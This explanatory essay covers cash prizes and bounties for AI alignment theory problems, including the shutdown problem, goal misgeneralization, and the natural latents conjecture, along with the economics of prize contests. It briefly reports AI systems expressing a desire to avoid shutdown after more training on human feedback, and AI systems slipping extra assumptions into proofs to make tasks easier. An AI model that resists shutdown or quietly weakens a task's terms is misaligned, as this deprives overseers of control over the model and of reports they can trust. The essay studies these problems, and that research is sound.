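# Small prizes and bounties for problems in AI alignment theory

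## What alignment theory prizes are and what they have paid for

Alignment theory prizes are money that researchers and small organisations publicly offer for answers to theoretical questions about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The practice goes back to 2017. Most offers have been between $500 and $50,000, and most appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people in the field post work in progress and argue about it.

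In April 2025 two such researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell, offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture about "natural latents", hidden quantities that explain why two sets of observations go together. That August they announced their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the offer. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, reports that the two had planned to try for the money but worked through the published proof instead, and after about 20 hours found a fatal flaw in one of its steps.

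### Contests and bounties

Rewards for work on alignment theory problems are offered through prize contests or bounties. In a prize contest, judges rank the entries received by a deadline, and the best ones win money. A bounty pays whoever first meets a stated condition, such as proving a conjecture or giving a counterexample to it.

The choice between a contest and a bounty depends largely on how precisely the sponsor can state the question. A contest can use a question as loose as "how can we make sure AI systems are open to being shut down?", because the judges only have to rank the entries. It does need judges whom the entrants trust, and enough entries to rank. A bounty can work with a single entrant and, in principle, no judges, but its condition must be precise enough that both sides will agree when someone has met it. A contest organiser can expect to spend the money by a known date,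 though perhaps on the best of a poor set of entries. A bounty sponsor may never pay anything, and a solver who nearly solves the problem earns nothing unless the sponsor gives partial credit, meaning payment for an entry that advances the question without settling it.

Many offers fall between a bounty and a prize. One is Wentworth's earlier *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem*, which is precisely defined. Alice picks a function, Bob sees its output for some random inputs but sees only part of each input, and the solver must work out which functions Alice should pick, and how often, to get the most information across to Bob. But the offer had a deadline, Wentworth would divide the money according to how useful each answer seemed, and variations on the problem could win part or all of it. When a reader worked out the limiting case in which Bob sees a very large number of outputs, Wentworth replied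 that this had earned at least some of the money, with the amount depending on what other answers came in.

Even the natural latents bounty, which asked for a proof, depended partly on judgement. Its terms allowed two or three times the original error, and Wentworth and Lorell would decide whether to accept anything much worse.

### What alignment theory is about

Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical side of alignment research, as opposed to experiments on existing models. The first-round winners that Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) chose in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* show some of its range. One entry classified the ways in which optimising a stand-in for a goal can go wrong, and another proved performance bounds for agents that learn goals from each other. Two problems recur in the prizes.

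The first is the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful agent that neither resists nor seeks being switched off. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns points for every square metre it cleans. If its owner switches it off halfway, it loses the points for the other half, so a clever enough cleaner has a reason to stay out of reach of the switch. Giving it points for being switched off can offset this, but too many would give it a reason to knock over a plant pot so that someone switches it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose entry took the largest award from AI Alignment Awards in 2023, requires that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, that it not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, because a cleaner that never moves meets the other two. Corrigibility is a broader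 term for an agent's readiness to accept correction, modification or shutdown by its operators.

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Suppose a family trains its dog to fetch the morning paper from the doorstep, then moves to a street of terraced houses, where the dog brings in the neighbours' papers too. The dog fetches as well as it ever did, but it had learned to bring any newspaper from any doorstep. At the old house, only one doorstep was in sight, so nobody could have distinguished that goal from the one the family intended.

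### Why the claims are hard to check

The dog also shows a limit of experiments. While two possible goals lead to the same behaviour, watching that behaviour can't reveal which goal the dog has, and by the time the behaviour differs, the dog is already loose in the new street. This hardly matters with a dog, but alignment theorists worry about agents far more capable than today's, where the first informative trial might also do serious harm.

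Researchers still learn a good deal about particular models from experiments, and one of the prizes on the shutdown problem went to an experimental paper. Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen had language models write test questions for other language models. AI Alignment Awards reported their finding that more training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown. This is evidence about those models and what they say when asked. Theorists usually want to make broader claims, such as that *any* agent with preferences of a certain kind will have a reason to interfere with its off switch. Experimenters can observe more of the relevant behaviour directly as AI agents take on longer tasks, but they can't test every possible agent.

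This makes entries hard to judge. In the discussion under their 2022 announcement, the organisers of AI Alignment Awards agreed that precise, quantifiable grading criteria would be preferable. They did not think anyone had yet defined goal misgeneralization or corrigibility well enough to write such criteria, so they asked, among other things, for entries that defined the shutdown problem more rigorously.

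One solution is to state a precise conjecture, and natural latents are a fair example. If a loaded die is rolled 1,000 times, the first 500 rolls help to predict the last 500, because both depend on how the die is loaded. Once the loading is known, the first batch adds almost nothing to the prediction, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the loading fairly well. The loading is then approximately a natural latent, which is a variable that accounts for the dependence between two observed variables and can be estimated from either one alone. Wentworth is interested in natural latents, as set out in the *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem*, because of a question about how agents can share concepts. Different agents see different data, so they must be able to recognise a shared concept, such as "apple", from different parts of the evidence.

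A natural latent can be "stochastic", meaning it may contain random noise of its own, or "deterministic", meaning each observed variable must also nearly determine its value. The conjecture was that if two variables have a stochastic natural latent to within some error, they also have a deterministic one with a comparable error.

People can check this claim, whether or not they think it important. For any given multiple of the error, a single probability distribution on which every deterministic latent does worse would refute it. Harwood and Gillen ran tens of hours of automated searches for examples that would undermine the conjecture, and became more confident in it. An outsider could also check a proof step by step, without needing a laboratory or having to trust whoever wrote it. Harwood and Gillen, who had taken up the subject partly to practice proofs of this sort, overturned a result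 on which the two people who knew the problem best had spent most of four months.

Human readers do miss bad steps, as Wentworth and Lorell had. A machine-checked proof removes most of that risk. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the argument in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails to follow. David Lorell (2026) published a Lean proof of the conjecture in August, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, with a much larger loss of accuracy than the one claimed in the failed proof. Lorell produced it with the help of language models and admitted he had not checked its internals very carefully, which is less worrying than it would be for an ordinary proof because a computer had checked the steps.

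Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the definitions as written, but someone still has to check that those definitions match what the author meant. One commenter on Lorell's post had seen AI systems slip in extra assumptions to make a task easier. Before the post went up, the same commenter had independently written the conjecture in Lean without AI, and Lorell's proof settled that version too. So the theorem is almost certainly the intended one. Lean cannot check whether it helps anybody build a safer AI system.

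### The main offers

The AI Alignment Prize was the earliest of the larger offers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded it and ran it with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. Mowshowitz and colleagues had planned to award $5,000 in the first round but awarded $15,000 after receiving more than 40 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) also raised the second round from $10,000 to $15,000. The third round paid the planned $10,000, as Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced that summer. The fourth paid $20,000, up from a promised minimum of $10,000, though entries had fallen to ten by then, according to LessWrong.

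AI Alignment Awards ran two concurrent essay contests, one on goal misgeneralization and one on the shutdown problem. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, funded them and lists a grant of $75,000 for the shutdown contest. The advertised top prize was $100,000, but the organisers said from the start that they expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000, and most were.

ALTER, a small Israeli organisation, funded a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's programme to base alignment on theorems about learning agents. Wentworth and Lorell offered the two natural latents bounties, one for the conjecture above and the other for showing that any two variables have a "maximal redund", roughly a single variable that captures everything one could learn equally well from either variable.

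| Offer | Years | Funder | Sum offered | Entries | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, four rounds | 2017–2018 | Paul Christiano | $5,000, then at least $10,000 a round | over 40, 37, 12 and 10 | $60,000 in 17 awards |
| AI Alignment Awards, two contests | 2022–2023 | Open Philanthropy | prizes of up to $100,000 | 118 | $61,000 in seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, plus honourable mentions of $1,000 |
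| ALTER prize | 2022–2023 | ALTER | $50,000 | 1 | nothing |
| Natural latents bounty: stochastic to deterministic | 2025 | Wentworth and Lorell | $500 | no formal entries | no payment announced |
| Natural latents bounty: maximal redund | 2025 | Wentworth and Lorell | $500 | no formal entries | no payment announced |

These sums are small even within the field. The Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) prize, for ideas on getting an AI system to report what it knows, drew 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners, according to LessWrong. That is about twice the total of all five offers in the table.

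As the last column shows, the two contests that took essays, papers and posts of many kinds paid out about $121,000 in main awards. The ALTER prize, which required a difficult new theorem or an unexpected new definition, paid nothing, and the two bounties for proofs have no announced payment. Theorems did win money in one of the open contests. Thornley's $16,000 entry contained two, and Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility proof about the same problem. But Thornley and Snyder chose which theorems to prove, and the contest would have accepted a good essay without one. When sponsors required new mathematics in a particular area, hardly anyone came forward. Five offers are too few to show how much of this is due to the difficulty, the money or the tiny number of people who know the relevant mathematics.

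To judge what the money bought, one has to know not just the sums but what each winner claimed, who entered, and whether anyone used the result. Judges can reward an entry without believing in its proposal. Wentworth, judging for AI Alignment Awards, wrote that Thane Ruthenis's $11,000 entry on goal misgeneralization was not particularly promising as a proposal, but praised its grasp of the problem. Entrants also differed between prizes. AI Alignment Awards named people who had never done alignment research as its main audience, whereas four of the six winners whom Mowshowitz and colleagues chose in their first round already belonged to one of two research institutes in the field. Whether anyone used the result is usually the hardest to find out. Wentworth and Lorell expected to build nearly all their later work on natural latents on the theorem they thought they had proved. A reader who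 extended Lorell's 2026 proof to more than two variables enjoyed the challenge but doubted that the problem mattered much to the wider research programme.

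## Why theorists offer money for answers to their own questions

### What the funders said they wanted

Funders sometimes offered prizes mainly to recruit researchers rather than to get an answer. Vanessa Kosoy's main stated reason for the $50,000 prize at ALTER was to hire people who would continue the learning-theoretic agenda. ALTER would consider a winner for a research job but did not guarantee one. Kosoy promised entrants no mentoring and saw this as an advantage because it would help identify researchers who could work with little guidance. The prize served partly as a job test, which was very long because entrants had to develop new mathematics.

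Wentworth and Lorell wanted the answer because it could simplify their own theory. The theory relied on stochastic natural latents, which required messy definitions and an extra assumption they disliked. Deterministic latents would have removed both problems, but the theory would have covered fewer cases unless the conjecture was true. Once they thought they had a proof, they announced in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they would rewrite an earlier paper in deterministic terms, removing its weakest parts. Their other conjecture, about maximal redunds, had been a low priority for a while. A good enough proof of it would also have settled the first conjecture and earned both bounties.

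The organisers of AI Alignment Awards said they wanted to find potential alignment researchers, raise awareness of the two problems, and make progress on them. They told newcomers not to worry about fully solving the problems, and admitted that at worst the contests could be distracting and confusing. By these aims, a contest could go fairly well without solving either problem, but Wentworth and Lorell would still be stuck if nobody proved their conjecture.

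### What else a prize can buy

A theorist who is about to build years of work on a result has good reason to pay someone to look for flaws in it. In October 2025 Lorell wrote, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, that "fortunately" Gillen and Harwood had shown him and Wentworth that they were wrong. Lorell and Wentworth had at first thought the flaw was more than 80% likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory. But their bounty offered $500 for a proof, some unstated fraction of that for a counterexample to the conjecture, and nothing for finding a mistake in their own argument.

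A bounty can also look like a bet on the conjecture if it pays for a counterexample, because the funder loses the money if the conjecture turns out to be false. A funder who offers money for a proof pays only if the conjecture is true, so the offer shows what they hope for but is little evidence of how sure they are. One reader of the maximal redund bounty asked Wentworth and Lorell how hard they expected the problem to be and how hard they had tried. The reader understood why they might not want to answer, since people would be less likely to try if they knew that two experts had already worked hard on the problem and failed.

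Prizes can also draw attention to neglected questions. The organisers of AI Alignment Awards knew of only a handful of serious attempts at their two problems. Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, agreed that almost nobody was working on it and was glad to see an effort to change that. But he thought researchers had already solved most of the technical problem, in papers with mathematical proofs that hardly anyone in the online discussion read. He thought the open question was how to force companies to use those methods. The contest, though, mostly drew people to the question as the organisers saw it.

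Finally, the funder of a prize pays only for success and can pay a stranger for a correct proof, while a grant-maker has to guess in advance who will do good work. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the reasoning behind grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports many independent alignment researchers. One of its managers, Oliver Habryka, recommended $100,000 for Kosoy although he had engaged relatively little with the learning-theoretic agenda and had found nobody who could explain it to him in fairly simple terms. He relied on references and on the understanding Kosoy had shown in other discussions. He also worried that generous grants would attract people who hoped to get away with little visible progress.

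### A $500 bounty and four months of pay

Suppose the "most of four months" Wentworth and Lorell spent on their conjecture came to three months of full-time work each, at $10,000 a month per person. Their time then cost 2 × 3 × $10,000 = $60,000, or 120 times the bounty.

The monthly rate is an assumption, but it is probably not too high. The $100,000 for Kosoy covered half a stipend for two years, so the whole stipend was about $100,000 a year. Bergal and colleagues also list $220,000 for a year's work by Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell. If each of these two recommendations was for one year, three months of the pair's work cost about $122,000, or 244 times the bounty.

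At $10,000 for a month of 160 hours, $500 buys eight hours of one researcher's time. An outside proof in the first week would have been a wonderful bargain, and the chance of getting one didn't have to be high. Say Wentworth and Lorell each spent a day writing the announcement and answering questions, at a cost of $1,000 between them. If the offer raised the chance of an early outside proof by *p*, they broke even when

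*p* × ($60,000 − $500) = $1,000,

which makes *p* about 1.7%, or one in sixty.

The bounty is a much worse deal for the solver. An outsider who needed the same six months would have earned about 52 cents an hour, and only if nobody else solved the problem first. Anyone who takes on such a problem for $500 must have other reasons. Harwood and Gillen wanted practice, and ARIA, a British government agency that pays for speculative research, funded Harwood's share of their work. The bounty had helped interest them in the problem, but a grant supported some of the most useful outside work on it.

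No outsider sent a proof in those four months, so the bounty saved Wentworth and Lorell none of the $60,000. It did bring them unpaid help from several readers, who posted partial approaches. One had a plan for a proof but found it too much work to finish, and posted it in case it helped someone else.

### The time it takes to judge

Running a prize takes time as well as money. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the AI Alignment Prize after its fourth round. A reader asked whether the money could do more good elsewhere. The reply was that the prize was still a good way to spend money, and that the main burden was the time it took. In another comment, someone asked whose time it took, and nobody replied.

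At the rate above, the second round's $15,000 in prizes would have bought 240 hours. If both organisers read all 37 entries, they did 74 readings, so judging cost more than the prizes if a reading took more than about three and a quarter hours on average. A blog post would probably take less time than that, but the 67-page winning paper would probably take more.

For a $500 bounty, the limit is only eight hours, and checking a serious attempt at a proof can easily take longer. Harwood and Gillen spent 20 hours on the published proof, then several more days confirming the flaw. A funder who received two or three wrong proofs of that quality would lose time worth far more than the bounty, unless entrants had to submit their proofs in Lean.

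Contest organisers can save time by asking for shorter entries. AI Alignment Awards limited entries to 500 words and planned to have students screen them if many came in. Holtman found it a bit strange to expect meaningful progress from essays of that length, judged first by students.

### Salaries, grants and mentoring

Vladimir Slepnev, who had suggested closing the AI Alignment Prize, came to doubt that prizes were the right tool. "Nobody will do good AI safety work just for a chance at 5K dollars," he wrote. After hearing from entrants and people who had decided not to enter, he concluded that the money would be better spent bringing more people into the field. He thought beginners needed gradual rewards, such as a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring, whereas a contest gave them a single high-stakes chance.

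Others in the discussion objected that money would not produce more mentors, because people able to mentor were already the field's scarcest resource and most of those with time to spare were already mentoring someone. Kosoy offered about four hours a week, especially to people interested in the learning-theoretic agenda, but did not know how to reach them. The discussion took place more than three years before the ALTER prize, and it helps explain Kosoy's interest in people who need little guidance.

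Mentoring is also expensive. In 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $316,000 to an eight-week programme that paired newcomers with seven established researchers, including Wentworth. That is more than five times what the AI Alignment Prize paid out over all four rounds. The fund's managers thought the programme had substantially increased the number of places for people who wanted to try alignment research, and reported that the vast majority of participants had a good experience. Nobody has compared the two approaches by following similar newcomers through a contest and a mentoring programme.

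A funder can also use someone else's contest to find people to support. The same fund paid for a retreat where winners of the Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest could meet professional researchers. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought the case for the grant was straightforward because the winners were presumably unusually likely to contribute.

### Whether funders reward only believers

A theorist who sets the question, funds the prize and helps choose the winner may end up paying people to agree. Most of the topics Kosoy listed for the ALTER prize belonged to one mathematical framework, which Kosoy had helped create. None of the topics would have easily fitted an excellent argument that it was the wrong framework.

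Holtman had a similar worry about AI Alignment Awards. He associated two of the four judges, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, with the view that only an entire scientific revolution could solve alignment. He wondered what would happen to more modest proposals, and volunteered to join the panel. Sam Bowman, a machine learning researcher, expected the judging to be fair but thought that large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from one small community would look suspicious to established researchers. The organisers replied that they had picked judges who had thought hard about these problems, that few people had, and that established researchers weren't the main audience. They also asked for suggestions of further judges. Their reply addresses the panel's competence better than Holtman's worry, because the few people who have thought hard about a neglected problem may well share a view of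 it.

Funders can deliberately pay for disagreement. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. Quintin Pope won one of the $50,000 first prizes for arguing that evolution provides no evidence for a particular scenario in which AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 outside the contest to the Forecasting Research Institute for what it considered the best recent challenge to its worldview, though it had already recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. Habryka applied similar reasoning to ordinary grants. He had never been very excited by the directions Turner chose, but Turner kept finding more in them than Habryka expected. Habryka thought it was more important to encourage work that showed he was partly wrong than work whose effects he could predict.

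A precise conjecture also gives some protection, because a proof is just as valid if the person who finds it thinks the whole programme is misguided. But such a person is unlikely to spend months looking for a proof.

### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

A 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won first prize in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize. A reader objected that the paper was already in the works and had merely come out at the right time. The reader saw little point in the award if the goal was to prompt work that would not otherwise have happened.

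Paul Christiano, who was putting up the money, disagreed. His long-term goal was a world where good alignment work reliably found funding and the people doing it had plenty of money. A rule against paying for work already under way would "save" money only in the sense that he would keep it instead of an alignment researcher. He also thought every winner would then need to make it look as if the prize had at least plausibly made a difference, which would make it very hard to find out whether it had. He already wished there were less pressure of that kind.

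Other readers mostly took his side. One pointed out that if the prize was meant to raise the prestige of alignment work, it did not matter whether it had motivated the winners, as long as people trusted the judges to reward usefulness. The critic accepted that it was hard to select for work that would not have happened without the prize and avoid side effects, but thought any reasonable standard would clearly have excluded this paper. When asked to suggest a rule, the critic declined because people would learn to game it.

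Christiano's argument is strong for his own prize because he wanted the winners to have money anyway, so the prize worked as a small grant even if it failed as an incentive. The argument would be much weaker for a funder who wanted one particular theorem and had no wish to support someone who would have proved it without a prize.

When the AI Alignment Prize closed, one reader repeated the complaint, saying they had lost interest after the first round because the winners seemed mostly to be established people who would have done the work anyway. Another replied that this was to be expected early on. In their view, paying top researchers for work they had already done was "burning cash" in the short run, but after a year or more promising outsiders might notice a steady source of money and work to compete for it. Funders would have to commit in advance to keep the prizes going for that to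 happen, but the AI Alignment Prize stopped after about a year.

A third reader suggested splitting the prize in two. One part would be a conventional award for prestige. The other would pay for any work that was good enough, minus any salary, grant or other prize its author had already received for it. Everitt and Hutter, who both had research posts, would probably have got nothing from the second part.

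## What small cash prizes attract: evidence from economics

### How much effort $5,000 should buy

Economists have a simple model of how hard people will work for a chance at a prize. They call it the Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose *n* equally able people compete for one prize of *V* dollars. Each decides how much effort to put in, counted in dollars, and each dollar of effort works like a raffle ticket, so an entrant's chance of winning is their share of everyone's effort. Someone who spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* can expect to come out ahead by

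*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

It makes sense to spend another dollar as long as that dollar adds more than a dollar to the expected prize money. The stopping point is where it adds exactly one dollar, and differentiating the first term shows that this happens when

*V* × *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1.

The entrants are all alike, so they all spend the same amount and *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Substituting this gives

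*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

With a $5,000 prize and 40 entrants, each entrant puts in work worth $5,000 × 39/1,600, or about $122. With ten entrants, each puts in $450 worth. At the same $10,000 a month as before, or $62.50 an hour, that is just under two hours each with 40 entrants and a little over seven with ten. The 40 entrants do slightly more work in total ($4,875 against $4,500), but it is divided into entries of about two hours each.

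People put much more work into their AI Alignment Prize entries than the formula predicts, though Slepnev could have cited it to support his doubt that a chance at $5,000 would get anyone to do good safety work. In the second round, 37 entries competed for $15,000. Even if that had been a single prize, the formula would predict only $394 worth of work per entry, or about six hours, and a 67-page paper takes much longer than that to write.

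### What the model leaves out

The model treats effort as a pure loss unless the entrant wins. But a paper can also count towards a thesis, a job or a grant. Suppose a share *r* of the cost of the work comes back to its author in some other way, win or lose. Each dollar of effort then really costs 1 − *r*, and the formula becomes

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²(1 − *r*)).

If *r* is 0.9, each of the 40 entrants spends about $1,219 instead of $122. Doubling the prize would only double their effort. As *r* approaches 1, the work becomes worth its author's effort even without a prize. Enjoyment has the same effect because it makes each hour of work less of a burden.

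Reputation adds to the value of winning. If the winner of a $5,000 prize also gains $20,000 from better job prospects, the contestants are competing for $25,000, and each of the 40 spends about $609.

Differences in skill usually reduce effort. Two equally skilled rivals for a $5,000 prize would each put in $1,250 worth of work. If one needs three hours to do what the other does in one, each would put in only about $940 worth, because the weaker has less hope of winning and the stronger doesn't need to try as hard.

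### Medals and money

The Royal Agricultural Society of England's prizes provide a long natural experiment on how much reputation matters. Every year the society announced which kinds of farm machine it would reward at the next year's show. It tested the entries, often on working farms, and gave the best ones cash or medals. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) collects records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939, and compares the number of entrants for each kind of machine as the prizes changed.

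Doubling the total cash offered brought in about 7% more entrants, and one extra medal brought in about 12% more. Estimates of the increase from a gold medal range from 22% to 94%, depending on which other factors were controlled for, and the lowest is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This wide range is unsurprising because the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years studied. When the number and size of cash prizes were analyzed separately, doubling the number raised entries by 23%, while making each prize larger, if anything, slightly reduced them.

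The prize money was about a third of the price of a single machine. In 1848 the manufacturers unanimously said that even winning didn't make up for the expense and lost time. They entered because winners could advertise the approval of the Society, which farmers trusted.

It is less clear that the prizes produced more inventions. Brunt and colleagues found no detectable effect on the number of patents over the whole century. They found an effect only in the 17 years from 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated through three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. In those years, an extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents, and doubling the cash with less than 1% more. The results for this period are more reliable because the Society could not pick machines that were already attracting inventors.

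The Royal Society of Arts, another British society, had less success with its prizes. It at first refused to give them for patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let entrants have both a patent and a prize. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of the Royal Society of Arts' awards, reports that inventors with something valuable to sell usually took out a patent and ignored the prizes. The proposal to subtract an author's salary and grants from an alignment prize would similarly give people with the best alternatives little reason to enter.

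### Whether more entrants help

An organiser who needs only one good answer may not mind if each person tries less hard in a field of 40 than in a field of ten, because 40 attempts might include an idea that ten would have missed.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this with data from TopCoder, which runs programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scored their programs. They competed in virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Some people who registered never turned up, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of competitors, mostly between 15 and 20, for reasons unrelated to the problem. The data covered 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting each problem in each room as a separate contest.

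Each additional rival lowered the average score, typically 283, by 4.6 points, so going from 15 rivals to 20 lowered it by about 8%. Under the formula, effort falls by 24% over the same range, although scores need not fall in proportion to effort. Additional rivals hardly changed the best score in the room.

This average combines two opposite results. About half the problems belonged to a single branch of programming and had a standard method. One was to work out how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 answers were correct. On problems like this, each extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points. Other problems combined several branches, and it was much harder to guess which approach would work. One, about passing and shooting in basketball, drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened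 it, 47 solved it. On mixed problems, each extra rival raised the best score by about 2.2 points. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant, but Boudreau and colleagues did not separately test whether the 2.2-point increase differs from zero.

About three quarters of these contests had no cash prize, and adding rivals lowered the average score in those by about the same amount. TopCoder's members cared about their public ratings, which some employers looked at.

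Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied how competition affects contestants of different skill levels. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, extra rivals had almost no effect on the weakest contestants. They discouraged better contestants more, though the effect shrank again near the very top. A crowded contest may therefore lose the most effort from people who are good but don't expect to win.

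### Solvers from other fields

A prize can also reach people whom the sponsor would never have thought to ask. The company InnoCentive relied on this when it published other firms' research problems and offered cash for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 of these problems in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009). The firms had already failed to solve most of them in their own laboratories. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166. The average prize was $29,689, and about ten people submitted a solution to each problem.

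The contest formula predicts that ten people competing for $29,689 will each put in $2,672 worth of work, or 43 hours at $62.50 an hour. Solvers who answered a survey reported spending 43 hours on average, a surprisingly close match. Some of the match must be luck, because the hourly rate is a guess and the respondents had tended to work on problems with smaller prizes and more entrants. Winners reported about 112 hours and losers about 33.

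The study's best-known result is that solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own expertise. They rated this distance on a scale from 1 to 7, and each additional point raised their odds of winning by about 3.3%. The effect is small and based on 39 winners, who already knew they had won when they gave the rating. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out entries by teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards.

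Almost two thirds of these solvers had a doctorate, and nearly three quarters of the winners had partly or entirely reused an existing solution, their own or someone else's. InnoCentive often found the answer to a chemistry problem in another science. The firms could recognise such answers because they had published their criteria in advance and could test them in a laboratory.

A much cheaper contest shows how well small prizes can work when the problem is suitable. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues, 2013) describes a search for a faster way to work out which gene segments had combined to make an antibody gene. The researchers removed all the biology from the problem and gave contestants 100,000 strings of letters, each built by joining three shorter strings from known lists and then corrupting the result.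 Contestants had to identify the original three. The contest ran on TopCoder for two weeks with $6,000 in prizes, and no contestant could win more than $500 a week.

Of the 733 people who took part, 122 submitted programs. None of the 122 was a computational biologist. Thirty of their programs were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and the three fastest ran nearly 1,000 times as fast. The submitters reported 2,684 hours of work, so the organisers paid about $2.24 an hour with their $6,000 in prizes. The formula gives about $49 of effort for each of 122 people competing for that sum. They worked an average of 22 hours each, so either they valued their time at a little over $2 an hour or they were working for something besides the money.

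The organisers first had to write a scoring rule that combined accuracy with speed and build three sets of test data, two of them hidden so that nobody could tune a program to the answers. TopCoder already had over 400,000 members looking for problems of this sort. A later paper, *Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019), describes three more contests whose entries beat established methods. It presents them as highlights, so they don't show how often such contests fail.

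### One large prize or several small ones

A computer scored the TopCoder entries, but two experiments on how to divide prize money used human judges, which makes them more like the alignment essay contests. For *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) ran a weekend contest in Mexico with a biotechnology company. They asked 184 people, working alone or in small teams, how digital technology could give small clinics access to expensive medical equipment. Half the entrants, chosen at random, competed for a single prize of $15,000, and the other half for ten prizes of $600 to $6,000 with the same total. Three experts scored each proposal without knowing which group it came from.

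About a third of the entrants in each group submitted something. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but the single prize produced significantly more novel proposals. In the published version, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) add that teams submitted more under the single prize. The entrants had signed up before they learned how the money would be divided, so the experiment cannot show which offer would have attracted more people. The prize was also not small for them, since $15,000 was about 79% of a Mexican software developer's yearly income.

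In *The Creativity Contest*, Bol, LaViers and Sandvik asked online workers to suggest questions that would catch inattentive survey-takers. They offered either one $100 prize or ten $10 prizes, and workers knew the prizes before deciding whether to enter. More people took part when there were ten small prizes, but their ideas scored about 8% lower for novelty and creativity, and they seem to have tried less hard.

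The researchers explain this with a footrace in which the prize goes to whoever looks best while running. A fast runner can't tell whether it is worth entering, because the result depends on the judges' taste. Ten prizes make entering less of a gamble. Bol and colleagues also varied who the judges were. More people entered when the judges were fellow workers, but entrants sent in more useful ideas when the judges were people who ran surveys and would have to use the ideas. Contestants try to guess what the judges want, which gives some support to Holtman's worry about AI Alignment Awards, since even perfectly fair judges can affect the entries if their views are known.

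### Applying this to alignment theory

Most of the successes above depended on an easy and reliable way to recognise a good answer. Suppose the true quality of contest entries follows a bell curve. A test that measures quality exactly will pick the best entry, which will on average be 2.16 standard deviations above the mean in a field of 40, compared with 1.54 in a field of ten. If the judges' scores instead have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, their favourite out of 40 will on average be 1.08 standard deviations above the mean, about as good as an exact test would find among four or five entries. The figure of 0.5 is invented, but the benefit of a large field is proportional to the correlation, whatever it is, and the judges still have to read every entry. So the TopCoder result on uncertain problems applies to alignment essays only in a weaker form, even though alignment problems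 are clearly uncertain.

The discouraging effect of extra rivals is probably the smallest of an alignment organiser's problems. The TopCoder rooms rarely had fewer than 15 people, whereas the AI Alignment Prize was down to ten entries by its last round and the ALTER prize received one. With a single entrant, the formula gives an effort of zero, because any entry would win. The organiser can prevent this by refusing to pay for poor work. In 1877 the agricultural society's judges tested several machines for binding sheaves of corn, decided that none worked well enough for the gold medal, and kept the competition open. An American manufacturer, Cyrus McCormick, won it the next year with an improved machine.

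At the Society's trials, everyone could see whether a machine had bound the sheaves. Getting such a clear result was expensive. In 1878 the trials cost an estimated £2,000 a year, while the Society's recorded cash prizes over the whole century came to about £13,300 at 1871 prices. A judge who withholds an alignment prize can usually justify the decision only with an opinion, and entrants who expect that may stay away.

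Solvers from distant fields can help only if they can understand the question without joining the field. Wentworth's puzzle about Alice and Bob meets this condition, as does the natural latents conjecture, which anyone who knows probability theory can read. A loose question about shutdown is also easy to read, but outsiders can't tell whether their answers are any good. Even the well-defined problems appeared mainly on websites for people already interested in alignment. Nobody has offered them to a pool of solvers like TopCoder's, so the lack of outside proofs is little evidence of what such a pool could do.

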